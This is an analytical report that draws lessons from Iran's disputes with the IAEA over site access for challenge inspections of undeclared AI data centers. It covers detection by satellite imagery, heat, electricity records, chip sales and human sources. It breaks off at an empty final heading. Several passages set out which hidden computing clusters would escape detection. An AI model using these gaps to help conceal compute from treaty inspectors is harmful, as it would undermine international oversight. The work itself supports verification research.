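# Lessons from Iran's site-access disputes for inspecting suspected undeclared AI data centers

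## Background: challenge inspections, the Iranian dispute and hidden computing power

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or undeclared, where one party to an agreement suspects another of a violation. The idea comes from arms control. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, any member state (the requesting state) can ask for an inspection of a site in another (the inspected state), and an international inspectorate carries it out.

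Researchers who draft agreements to limit AI development have borrowed the idea of challenge inspections, because the computers that train the most capable AI systems can sit in a building that its owner never reports. No AI agreement with such inspections exists, but nuclear inspectors have experience visiting suspected sites, much of it in Iran. From 2003 onward, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asked to visit a series of sites that Iran had not declared, some of them military. Iran delayed or refused access, claimed sovereignty, and cleaned out or tore down some buildings before the inspectors arrived.

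### Why declared sites are not enough

Verification usually starts with a state declaring its facilities. Inspectors then check that what happens there matches the declaration. This works well against cheating at declared facilities but does little against a state that leaves one out. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared reactors at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center while Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared uranium enrichment in other buildings in the same complex.

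Iran is a more recent example of the same gap. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, counts hundreds of routine inspections a year there and more than 1,000 person-days of work in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). In a May 2025 document, the IAEA confirmed that all of Iran's declared enrichment remained under its supervision. It also concluded that it could not vouch for the program as a whole, because inspectors had found traces of nuclear material at undeclared places and Iran had not credibly explained where the material came from or where it had gone. Inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Routine inspections at known facilities mostly check whether it is correct.

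Work on AI makes the same split. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that declared computing follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared computing. For the second task, inspectors would have to account for all the work done in known data centers and separately establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Much of the technology they discuss, such as security features inside chips or sensors that measure a cluster's power use, cannot help with an undiscovered data center, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can attach a sensor or trust a reading.

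A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit a specific site suspected of being a hidden data center when satellite images or an informant cannot settle the question. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make non-cooperation a violation in its own right, so that a refusal counts against the state without inspectors having to prove what is at the site. But each inspection covers only one site, which someone must first identify.

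### The IAEA's three routes to an undeclared place

The oldest route is the special inspection. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires of states without nuclear weapons. Iran declares its nuclear material under this agreement, and inspectors routinely visit the declared facilities. If the IAEA judges that the information the state has provided, including its explanations, is inadequate for the agency's task, it can call for a special inspection, which may include places beyond the declared facilities. The state still has to agree to access, and a dispute goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The IAEA has hardly ever used this power. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA did not call for one in any of the Iranian cases listed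 below.

After Iraq, the IAEA wanted a less dramatic form of inspection. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model text, widens what a state must report and gives inspectors a right to short-notice visits, called complementary access. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, which can fall to two hours only when they are already at a declared site and want to see another building there. The two-hour notice would not apply to a lone hall on an army base with no declared facility nearby.

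The 24 hours' notice does not guarantee that inspectors will get access when it ends. Before visiting a place away from any declared facility, the IAEA ordinarily has to raise its question with the state and give it a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Much of the later argument with Iran was about these qualifications.

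The third route came with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. It kept the Additional Protocol as the basis for access and added a procedure for disputes over undeclared places, which allowed at most 24 days between the IAEA's request and Iran's compliance. The IAEA based its 2020 requests on the Protocol and did not invoke this procedure.

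The IAEA's access rights in Iran have changed over time. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, when it stopped after the IAEA Board reported its case to the UN Security Council. It applied the Protocol again from January 2016 to February 2021 as part of the JCPOA. Iran's parliament never ratified the Protocol. Between 2006 and 2016, and again since 2021, the IAEA has had only the ordinary safeguards agreement to rely on.

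None of these routes is a challenge inspection in the strict sense. A government can pass the IAEA a tip, and several did, but the agency decides whether to ask for a visit. The Iranian cases are therefore better evidence about what happens after an inspectorate asks than about what happens when one rival formally accuses another.

### The dispute in outline

The table lists the main requests for access. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) gives the years of access for Lavisan-Shian, Turquz-Abad, Marivan and Varamin. It dates the first request for Marivan to 2019, but the formal request under the Protocol came in January 2020.

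| Site | Year of request | Year of access |
|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran | 2003 | 2003 |
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | 2004 | 2004 |
| Parchin military complex, first request | 2004 | 2005 |
| Parchin military complex, a different building | 2012 | 2015 |
| Turquz-Abad, a warehouse in Tehran | 2019 | 2019 |
| Marivan, an explosives test site | 2019 or 2020 | 2020 |
| Varamin, a former pilot plant | 2020 | 2020 |
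| Declared enrichment sites bombed in June 2025 | 2025 | None by November 2025 |

The table can make the inspection system look more effective than it was. Inspectors got into every undeclared site listed, usually within a year or so, but the table doesn't show that Iran had first removed soil, equipment or whole buildings from several of them. The table also covers only a selection of sites. Albright and colleagues, who have long pressed for a harder line on Iran, count roughly 15 other major sites from the nuclear weapons program that Iran ran in the early 2000s.

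The last row belongs to a different phase of the dispute. On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because it had failed to cooperate on the undeclared sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities that month and attacked the country again in 2026. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps toward resuming inspections. Rauf reports that when UN sanctions returned later that month, Iran suspended cooperation everywhere except at the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor. By then, a dispute that began over workshops and warehouses had left inspectors unable to monitor the main declared facilities.

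### What an AI data center is, and what a draft agreement would limit

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized chips that do many simple calculations at once. The chips sit in servers, which are joined by fast network links so that they can work on one task together. The rest of the building mostly supplies electricity and removes heat. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

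The number of chips matters because of how developers make AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters over and over until its outputs improve. The size of a training run is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. How long a run takes follows from a simple division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice)

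A developer with few chips can in principle do the same training run as one with many, but it may take years. That is why frontier developers train on thousands of chips, and why Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

The training limits used here come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

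The draft also limits hardware, because inspectors can't count operations in a building they have never entered. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a location, work on a task together or have a fast enough connection, a definition meant to stop owners from splitting a large cluster on paper. States would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of every chip in them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

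An owner who stays under the hardware limit could break the training ban only very slowly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. In under five days, they could match the training run behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

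This is also why a nearly complete declaration would not be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and depends little on their share of the total. A country could truthfully declare 99 percent of a million chips and still have an undeclared cluster of 10,000. In 2025, they thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might start building them once they saw what was at stake.

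Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that held over the year since they published, 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 3 × 10^24 then, and a limit on hardware would have to tighten at the same pace to give the same protection. The draft's ban on much AI research is supposed to stop these algorithmic improvements. Without such a ban, the smallest hidden cluster that inspectors need to worry about shrinks every year.

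### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Scher and colleagues build their agreement around the United States and China, whose governments would jointly approve challenge inspections. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. That is still true in early December 2026, though the two governments have begun to talk about AI.

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models in the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China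 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that both had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

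None of these announcements limits training or computing power, or grants a right to visit sites. Governments choose what to report through an incident channel. The existing limits are American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington tightened again in November. These controls could make a future agreement harder to verify, because a full register of the chips in China would have to include smuggled ones, and their owners have a reason to leave them off.

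Even so, researchers are studying verification between the two countries. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore what such cooperation could and could not achieve, drawing on past cases.

### The test case: a hall on an army base

A concrete example helps show whether a lesson from Iran carries over. Suppose that an agreement like MIRI's is in force. The inspected state has declared its data centers, and inspectors visit them without trouble. Another member state comes to suspect that a large, undeclared hall on an army base holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. The base has real military secrets unrelated to AI, and the hall could instead contain an ordinary military computer center or no computers at all.

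Ten thousand chips is 625 times the draft's limit of 16 for an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 chips at about $500,000, so the chips alone would cost about $310 million, which an army could plausibly hide in its budget. The cluster is also close to the smallest that they think intelligence services could probably find, so the case is neither hopeless nor easy.

A hall with 10,000 H100 chips running near full load would draw about 10 to 13 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 10,000 American homes. This is a calculation for a hypothetical hall. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling adds perhaps 300 to 600 more, for a total of 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a hall filled with them could reach the same computing power with noticeably less electricity.

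## How a hidden AI data center can be noticed from outside

A state can't ask to visit the hall on the army base until someone has noticed it. Anyone who buys satellite images can look for some of the signs. Others are in the records of power companies and chip sellers, and the people who built the hall or work there know the rest.

How noticeable a data center is from outside depends mostly on its size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and examined a question the proposals leave open, which is how small a site can get before each detection method stops working. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Detection quickly gets much harder below that size. If the owner does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten don't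 think anyone can fully rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The hall in the test case is at the bottom of that range.

### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, looks for this equipment first. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

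The fans also give a rough idea of how much computing is inside. Epoch AI uses a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, and then estimates the computers' power use from that capacity. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implies. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

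Governments and private groups can collect satellite images without asking permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one pass over a country the size of China would cost about $140 million, which a large government could afford. It would then have to decide which of millions of buildings to examine more closely.

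Koopmanschap and Barten use statistics on American buildings to estimate when a site stops standing out. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, equipment that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of the rest. A bank of towers next to a small building is therefore odd. Smaller clusters use more ordinary equipment:

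| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | What else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

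The evidence that images can reveal data centers as small as 10 megawatts comes from a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published an image classifier that sorts pictures of buildings into data centers and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

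That is very little evidence for a threshold. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A perfect score above 10 megawatts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since even 20 correct answers out of 20 would be compatible with a program that misses one site in seven. A test sample can also contain only data centers that somebody already knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

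Some large data centers lack the usual sign, obvious fans on the outside. Amazon's standard design has none, according to Epoch AI, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

A bigger problem for an agreement is that cooling equipment indicates power, while the agreement limits computing, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computer power, or 1.2 kilowatts each. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 megawatts, which falls into the gap in Clymer's sample, and a hall drawing 10 megawatts would hold about 23,000. If the smallest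 site that analysts can spot stays at 10 megawatts, the amount of computing that can go unnoticed will more than double.

### Heat

Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. An office building, by contrast, warms and cools with its working hours.

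Satellites can collect infrared images without permission. Drones get much closer, and Epoch AI sometimes uses their thermal images to work out when a data center has started operating. But drones need access to the airspace, and an army is unlikely to let a rival fly them over its base.

Heat emissions can't distinguish one kind of computing from another. A military computer center that runs weather models gives off as much heat as an AI cluster with the same power draw, and the heat from a factory that works around the clock could be similarly steady.

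### Electricity demand

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data center's demand hardly changes, so it appears in a power company's records as a high, flat line. A utility would certainly see a 10-megawatt load, but it would also see many others like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese and company-owned sites. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

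A data center that draws less power is harder to pick out because more sites have similar loads. At 1 megawatt, there are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, and supermarkets, hotels and cold stores have similar loads. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of electricity customers with comparable loads.

Electricity records are much harder to get than satellite images because they belong to a utility that the inspected state controls. An agreement could give the inspectorate a right to see them, but without one, a rival government would have to spy. The records also don't cover a base with its own power plant, although analysts can recognize the exhaust stacks of large gas turbines from above. The records are still worth having because they are independent of the images. A building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity, so checking both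 sources narrows the list of suspected sites more than checking either alone.

### Construction and grid connections

A large site is often easiest to spot before it opens. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they are frequent and show when someone clears land and when roofs go on. Epoch AI's researchers used this method to find an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi. They knew which county to search because *The New York Times* had reported that Amazon was building data centers there. They scanned images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

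Grid connections also help identify a data center, though they look different from country to country. An American substation is usually an open concrete lot full of transformers and cables. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors.

Construction also produces paperwork. Backup generators burn diesel, so in the United States their owners normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could also reveal hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. But a foreign army base is unlikely to put its permits online, and suppliers may not know where their equipment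 ends up.

Images of a building site can't establish what the building is for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from them. Underground sites are even harder to assess. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from buried machinery, but they have to be nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to hide a data center, and say satellites could best detect them during construction and maintenance.

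Using all these sources, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 15 percent from the same project, but that figure is older and counts chips regardless of their speed.

Neither figure is a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and most of its leads come from company announcements, news reports and other databases. Much of the missing half is probably in data centers under 100 megawatts that nobody has tried to hide and Epoch AI hasn't yet covered. The survey shows that a small private group can locate a large amount of computing when the owners don't mind being found. It is still unknown how well the same methods would work against an owner trying to hide a site.

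### Chip sales records

Another approach is to count chips instead of looking for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they know who their customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten use totals from Epoch AI, which puts the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

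Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these as well, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would fill about 100 halls like the one in the test case. Even when the owner of the chips is known, their location may not be, because a company with 200,000 registered chips could keep 10,000 of them at an unreported address.

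Sales records are most useful to governments that have power over the sellers. For American chips, those are the United States and its allies, while China would know more about chips from Chinese factories. Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from public documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) links 88 of the 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers to the military, the defense industry or groups under US sanctions. However, Strider sells this kind of intelligence, and a link to a sanctioned group does not show that an organization has a hidden cluster.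 A military that was breaking a treaty would also have good reason to stop publishing its procurement documents.

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centers. They argue that a state with 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of that size, and that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chips are easier to track from the factory because few factories can make them. If this tracking works, inspectors would only have to search for chips that someone had set aside before the agreement began.

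*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, the forecasters expect 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records lead to the rest. The other 1.5 percent could stay hidden.

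In the part of the scenario where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. China has to divert the chips before the deal takes effect, because both sides track new ones afterward. The forecasters estimate that a competent effort, begun a year ahead, could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that no hidden project exists, because of improved technology such as lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. They are less sure about detection without that technology, but still think the other side would very likely detect a project of that size.

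The forecasters can tolerate such a large hidden cluster because they think it would have too little computing power to keep up. They expect it to need more than a decade to develop AI that could give China a decisive advantage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves far less room for hidden computing power. Under its assumptions, 500,000 H100s working together would pass its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. Whether an undetected 0.25 percent is tolerable therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

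### Staff and whistleblowers

People can report what images don't show, including which chips are in the building and what those chips are doing. A large cluster needs a fair number of people to run it. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults, such as a loose or dirty network connection, need manual repair by a technician. The researchers who design the training run are scarcer. Scher and Thiergart put the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing at hundreds to thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of where they work.

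Intelligence services can recruit sources and track people's careers without the inspected state's permission, but an inspectorate can hold formal interviews only if the state lets its citizens talk. Whistleblowers decide for themselves whether to come forward, often at great personal risk, and smaller sites have fewer people who might do so.

All of this evidence is easy to misread. An AI researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, a bank or a legal military program. An informant may be mistaken or lying, and a government that passes on a tip may have its own motives. Even so, Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and available within a year, and whistleblower programs and interviews work for many kinds of agreement.

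Intercepted communications are of limited use because the distinctive traffic of a training run, in which chips constantly exchange intermediate results, stays on the cluster's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten think the traffic entering and leaving the site gives a weak signal at best.

### Why a centrifuge hall is harder to see

Iran's hidden sites were much harder to notice from outside than a large AI data center would be. A gas centrifuge uses little power once it is up to speed. As a rule of thumb, a hall that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year needs on the order of 100 kilowatts. The hall needs no cooling towers and fits in an ordinary industrial building. Several of the places inspectors later asked to see looked just as ordinary, and an analyst looking at Tehran from above would have had no reason to pick out the Kalaye Electric workshop or the Turquz-Abad warehouse.

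The hall in the test case draws about 100 times as much power as that centrifuge hall, so large AI sites are easier to notice than the Iranian experience suggests. Small ones are about as hard to notice as that experience suggests. A cluster of 100 H100s draws roughly 100 kilowatts and fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling equipment looks like an ordinary shop's. On the draft treaty's assumptions, such a cluster would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and 1,000 H100s would reach it in 12 days. External signs could expose the kind of site that trains frontier models today, but they would miss these smaller clusters. To find them, an inspectorate would depend on chip records, human sources and luck.

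### The signs at the army base

If the hall on the base is full of H100s, it should have cooling towers or a large chiller plant out of proportion to its size. A requesting state could see these in commercial images, use infrared to check that the building is active, and look at older images to find out when the equipment arrived. A hall built in the past year with a new substation would be more suspicious. If the hall held newer chips instead, the cooling plant could be less than half as big, and the hall might not attract attention.

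The other features are weaker evidence on a base than in a business park. Bases often have backup generators, fences and their own power supply anyway. The state can keep aircraft away, its utility won't hand over the records, and there are no public permits. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because doing so could make verification much harder.

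Good images, correctly interpreted, would show that the army runs a large computer hall that isn't on the list of AI data centers. That may be legal, since the draft requires states to declare clusters of AI chips, and the hall might instead hold conventional processors for logistics or code-breaking, which need much the same cooling. Only evidence about the chips could distinguish the two from outside. A purchase of 10,000 H100s might leave a trail through a seller or a bank, and a technician might describe the servers. The requesting state would probably have to get either kind of evidence from its intelligence service.

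## When the tip comes from a rival's intelligence service

If the requesting state learns about the chips on the army base from its spies, the inspected state can claim that an enemy fabricated the evidence. Iran has made this claim for about twenty years, including about information that led inspectors to traces of uranium.

At least one IAEA access request began with public evidence rather than intelligence. In 2004, Albright's institute published commercial satellite images of the clean-up at Lavisan-Shian, and the IAEA used them to ask for access, as Albright and colleagues recall. Later requests relied much more on documents from foreign governments.

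### The "alleged studies" documents

In 2004, American intelligence obtained electronic documents that seemed to come from an Iranian nuclear weapons program. US officials showed some of them to the IAEA the next year. The documents described uranium conversion, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose section to hold what could be a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called this work the "alleged studies", and Iran said the documents were forged.

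The dispute was hard to settle because Iran couldn't examine much of the evidence. The governments that supplied the documents limited what the IAEA could show or give Iran. These limits gave Iran an easy reason not to answer, and the IAEA complained that they made detailed discussions more difficult.

The IAEA spent several years gathering other material. By November 2011, when it published a 14-page annex on the subject, it had information from ten member states and from a foreign scientist who had worked on the program, according to IPS (2011). IPS thought the evidence was substantial for the years before 2003 and shaky for the years after. In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) said it had found the information credible overall because the sources were varied and independent, included Iran itself, and agreed on the technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates.

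Agreement among sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Ten governments can pass on copies of the same document, and a competent forger would get the names and dates right. Iran's own statements are better corroboration because no foreign intelligence service wrote them.

The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. Its Board stopped considering the matter that December, as part of the settlement around the JCPOA. Iran has cited that decision ever since as a reason not to answer questions about the past.

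### The archive and the warehouse at Turquzabad

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a building in Tehran and took a large part of the weapons program's records, about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them in April. The IAEA now has the whole archive, according to Albright and colleagues.

On September 27, 2018, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and urged the IAEA to inspect it. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, responded within days that it took no information at face value and assessed everything with its own expertise. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran* (Kamalvandi, 2020), an Iranian official's case against the agency, quotes Amano's statement to argue that the IAEA was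 failing to live up to it.

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes how the IAEA followed up the claim. Commercial satellite images showed people removing items from the site between mid-July and mid-August 2018, before Netanyahu's speech. From early November, they showed the ground being scraped and landscaped. In January 2019, the IAEA asked Iran whether it had stored nuclear material there, and Iran said no. In February, the agency asked about the movement of shipping containers since 2010, and later that month inspectors visited and took samples.

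The containers were gone, but the samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Further analysis found particles of low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. These resembled particles that inspectors had found in Iran years earlier and traced to imported centrifuge parts.

Israel had named the warehouse, but the IAEA took the samples itself and had them analyzed. The results showed that nuclear material or contaminated equipment had been there, though not where it went. The IAEA believes that Iran dismantled some containers on the spot and moved others away intact, and it still doesn't know where the intact ones are.

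### Two sites that Iran refused to open in 2020

In July and August 2019, the IAEA sent Iran three letters about other suspected activities and attached the information behind each one. In one, it asked about a uranium metal disc that had apparently been drilled and chemically processed around 2003, at a location the agency did not yet know. It later identified the location as Lavisan-Shian but decided another visit would be pointless because Iran had leveled the site in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors instead checked a declared laboratory that held similar discs, but the results were inconclusive.

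The other two letters gave exact coordinates. The IAEA suspected that Iran had processed and converted uranium ore at Varamin in 2003 and demolished most of the buildings there in 2004. It also suspected that Iran had used or stored nuclear material where it tested explosives at Marivan, and noted that someone had begun clearing part of that site in July 2019.

Iran did not answer the letters or three rounds of reminders, as the IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (March 2020). On January 26 and 27, 2020, the agency notified Iran that it wanted to take samples at the two sites on January 28 and 30. Iran refused on January 27. In a letter the next day, it said it would not recognize "any allegation on past activities" and cited the JCPOA and the Board's 2015 decision.

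The IAEA replied that its requests were based on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol and had nothing to do with the JCPOA. According to its June 2020 report of the same title, the agency gave Iran more of its reasons on May 21, after two rounds of talks in Tehran. These included open-source information and information Iran had supplied in 2003. Iran answered on June 2 that it was willing to satisfy the requests but that "legal ambiguities" remained. It added that the matter wasn't urgent and that nobody should call its position a denial.

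Iran had a point when it questioned the urgency of the investigation. In *Iran's Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns*, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, found no indication in the IAEA's report that any of the suspected activities were continuing. But the agency was also trying to find out where the uranium was now, which still mattered even if the activities had ended.

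On June 19, the Board called on Iran to provide prompt access to both sites, in a resolution also titled *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). Twenty-five members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained. Rafael Grossi, who had become head of the IAEA in December 2019, traveled to Tehran in August and settled the dispute in a joint statement with Iran, which the IAEA (2020) published on August 26.

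The wording helped both sides. Iran agreed to provide access "voluntarily", so it did not have to concede that the IAEA had a right to it. The agency stated that "in this present context", and based on the information it had, it had no further questions and no requests to visit other undeclared places. That reassured Iran that the archive would not immediately lead to a third and fourth request, but the agency could still make one if new information justified it.

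Inspectors visited both sites in August and September. The IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) that samples from both contained processed uranium.

The visits also tested one of Iran's claims of forgery. Iran said in 2022 that the IAEA had shown it "fabricated" photographs of bunkers at Marivan, but the agency said the photographs matched both commercial satellite images and what its inspectors had seen at the site. Iran also said that Varamin had produced sodium sulfate until 2004, but neither the satellite images nor the samples supported this. Iran's only new explanation in 2022 for the uranium particles was sabotage by a third party, and the IAEA noted that Iran had offered no evidence for it.

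### The IAEA's conclusions in May 2025

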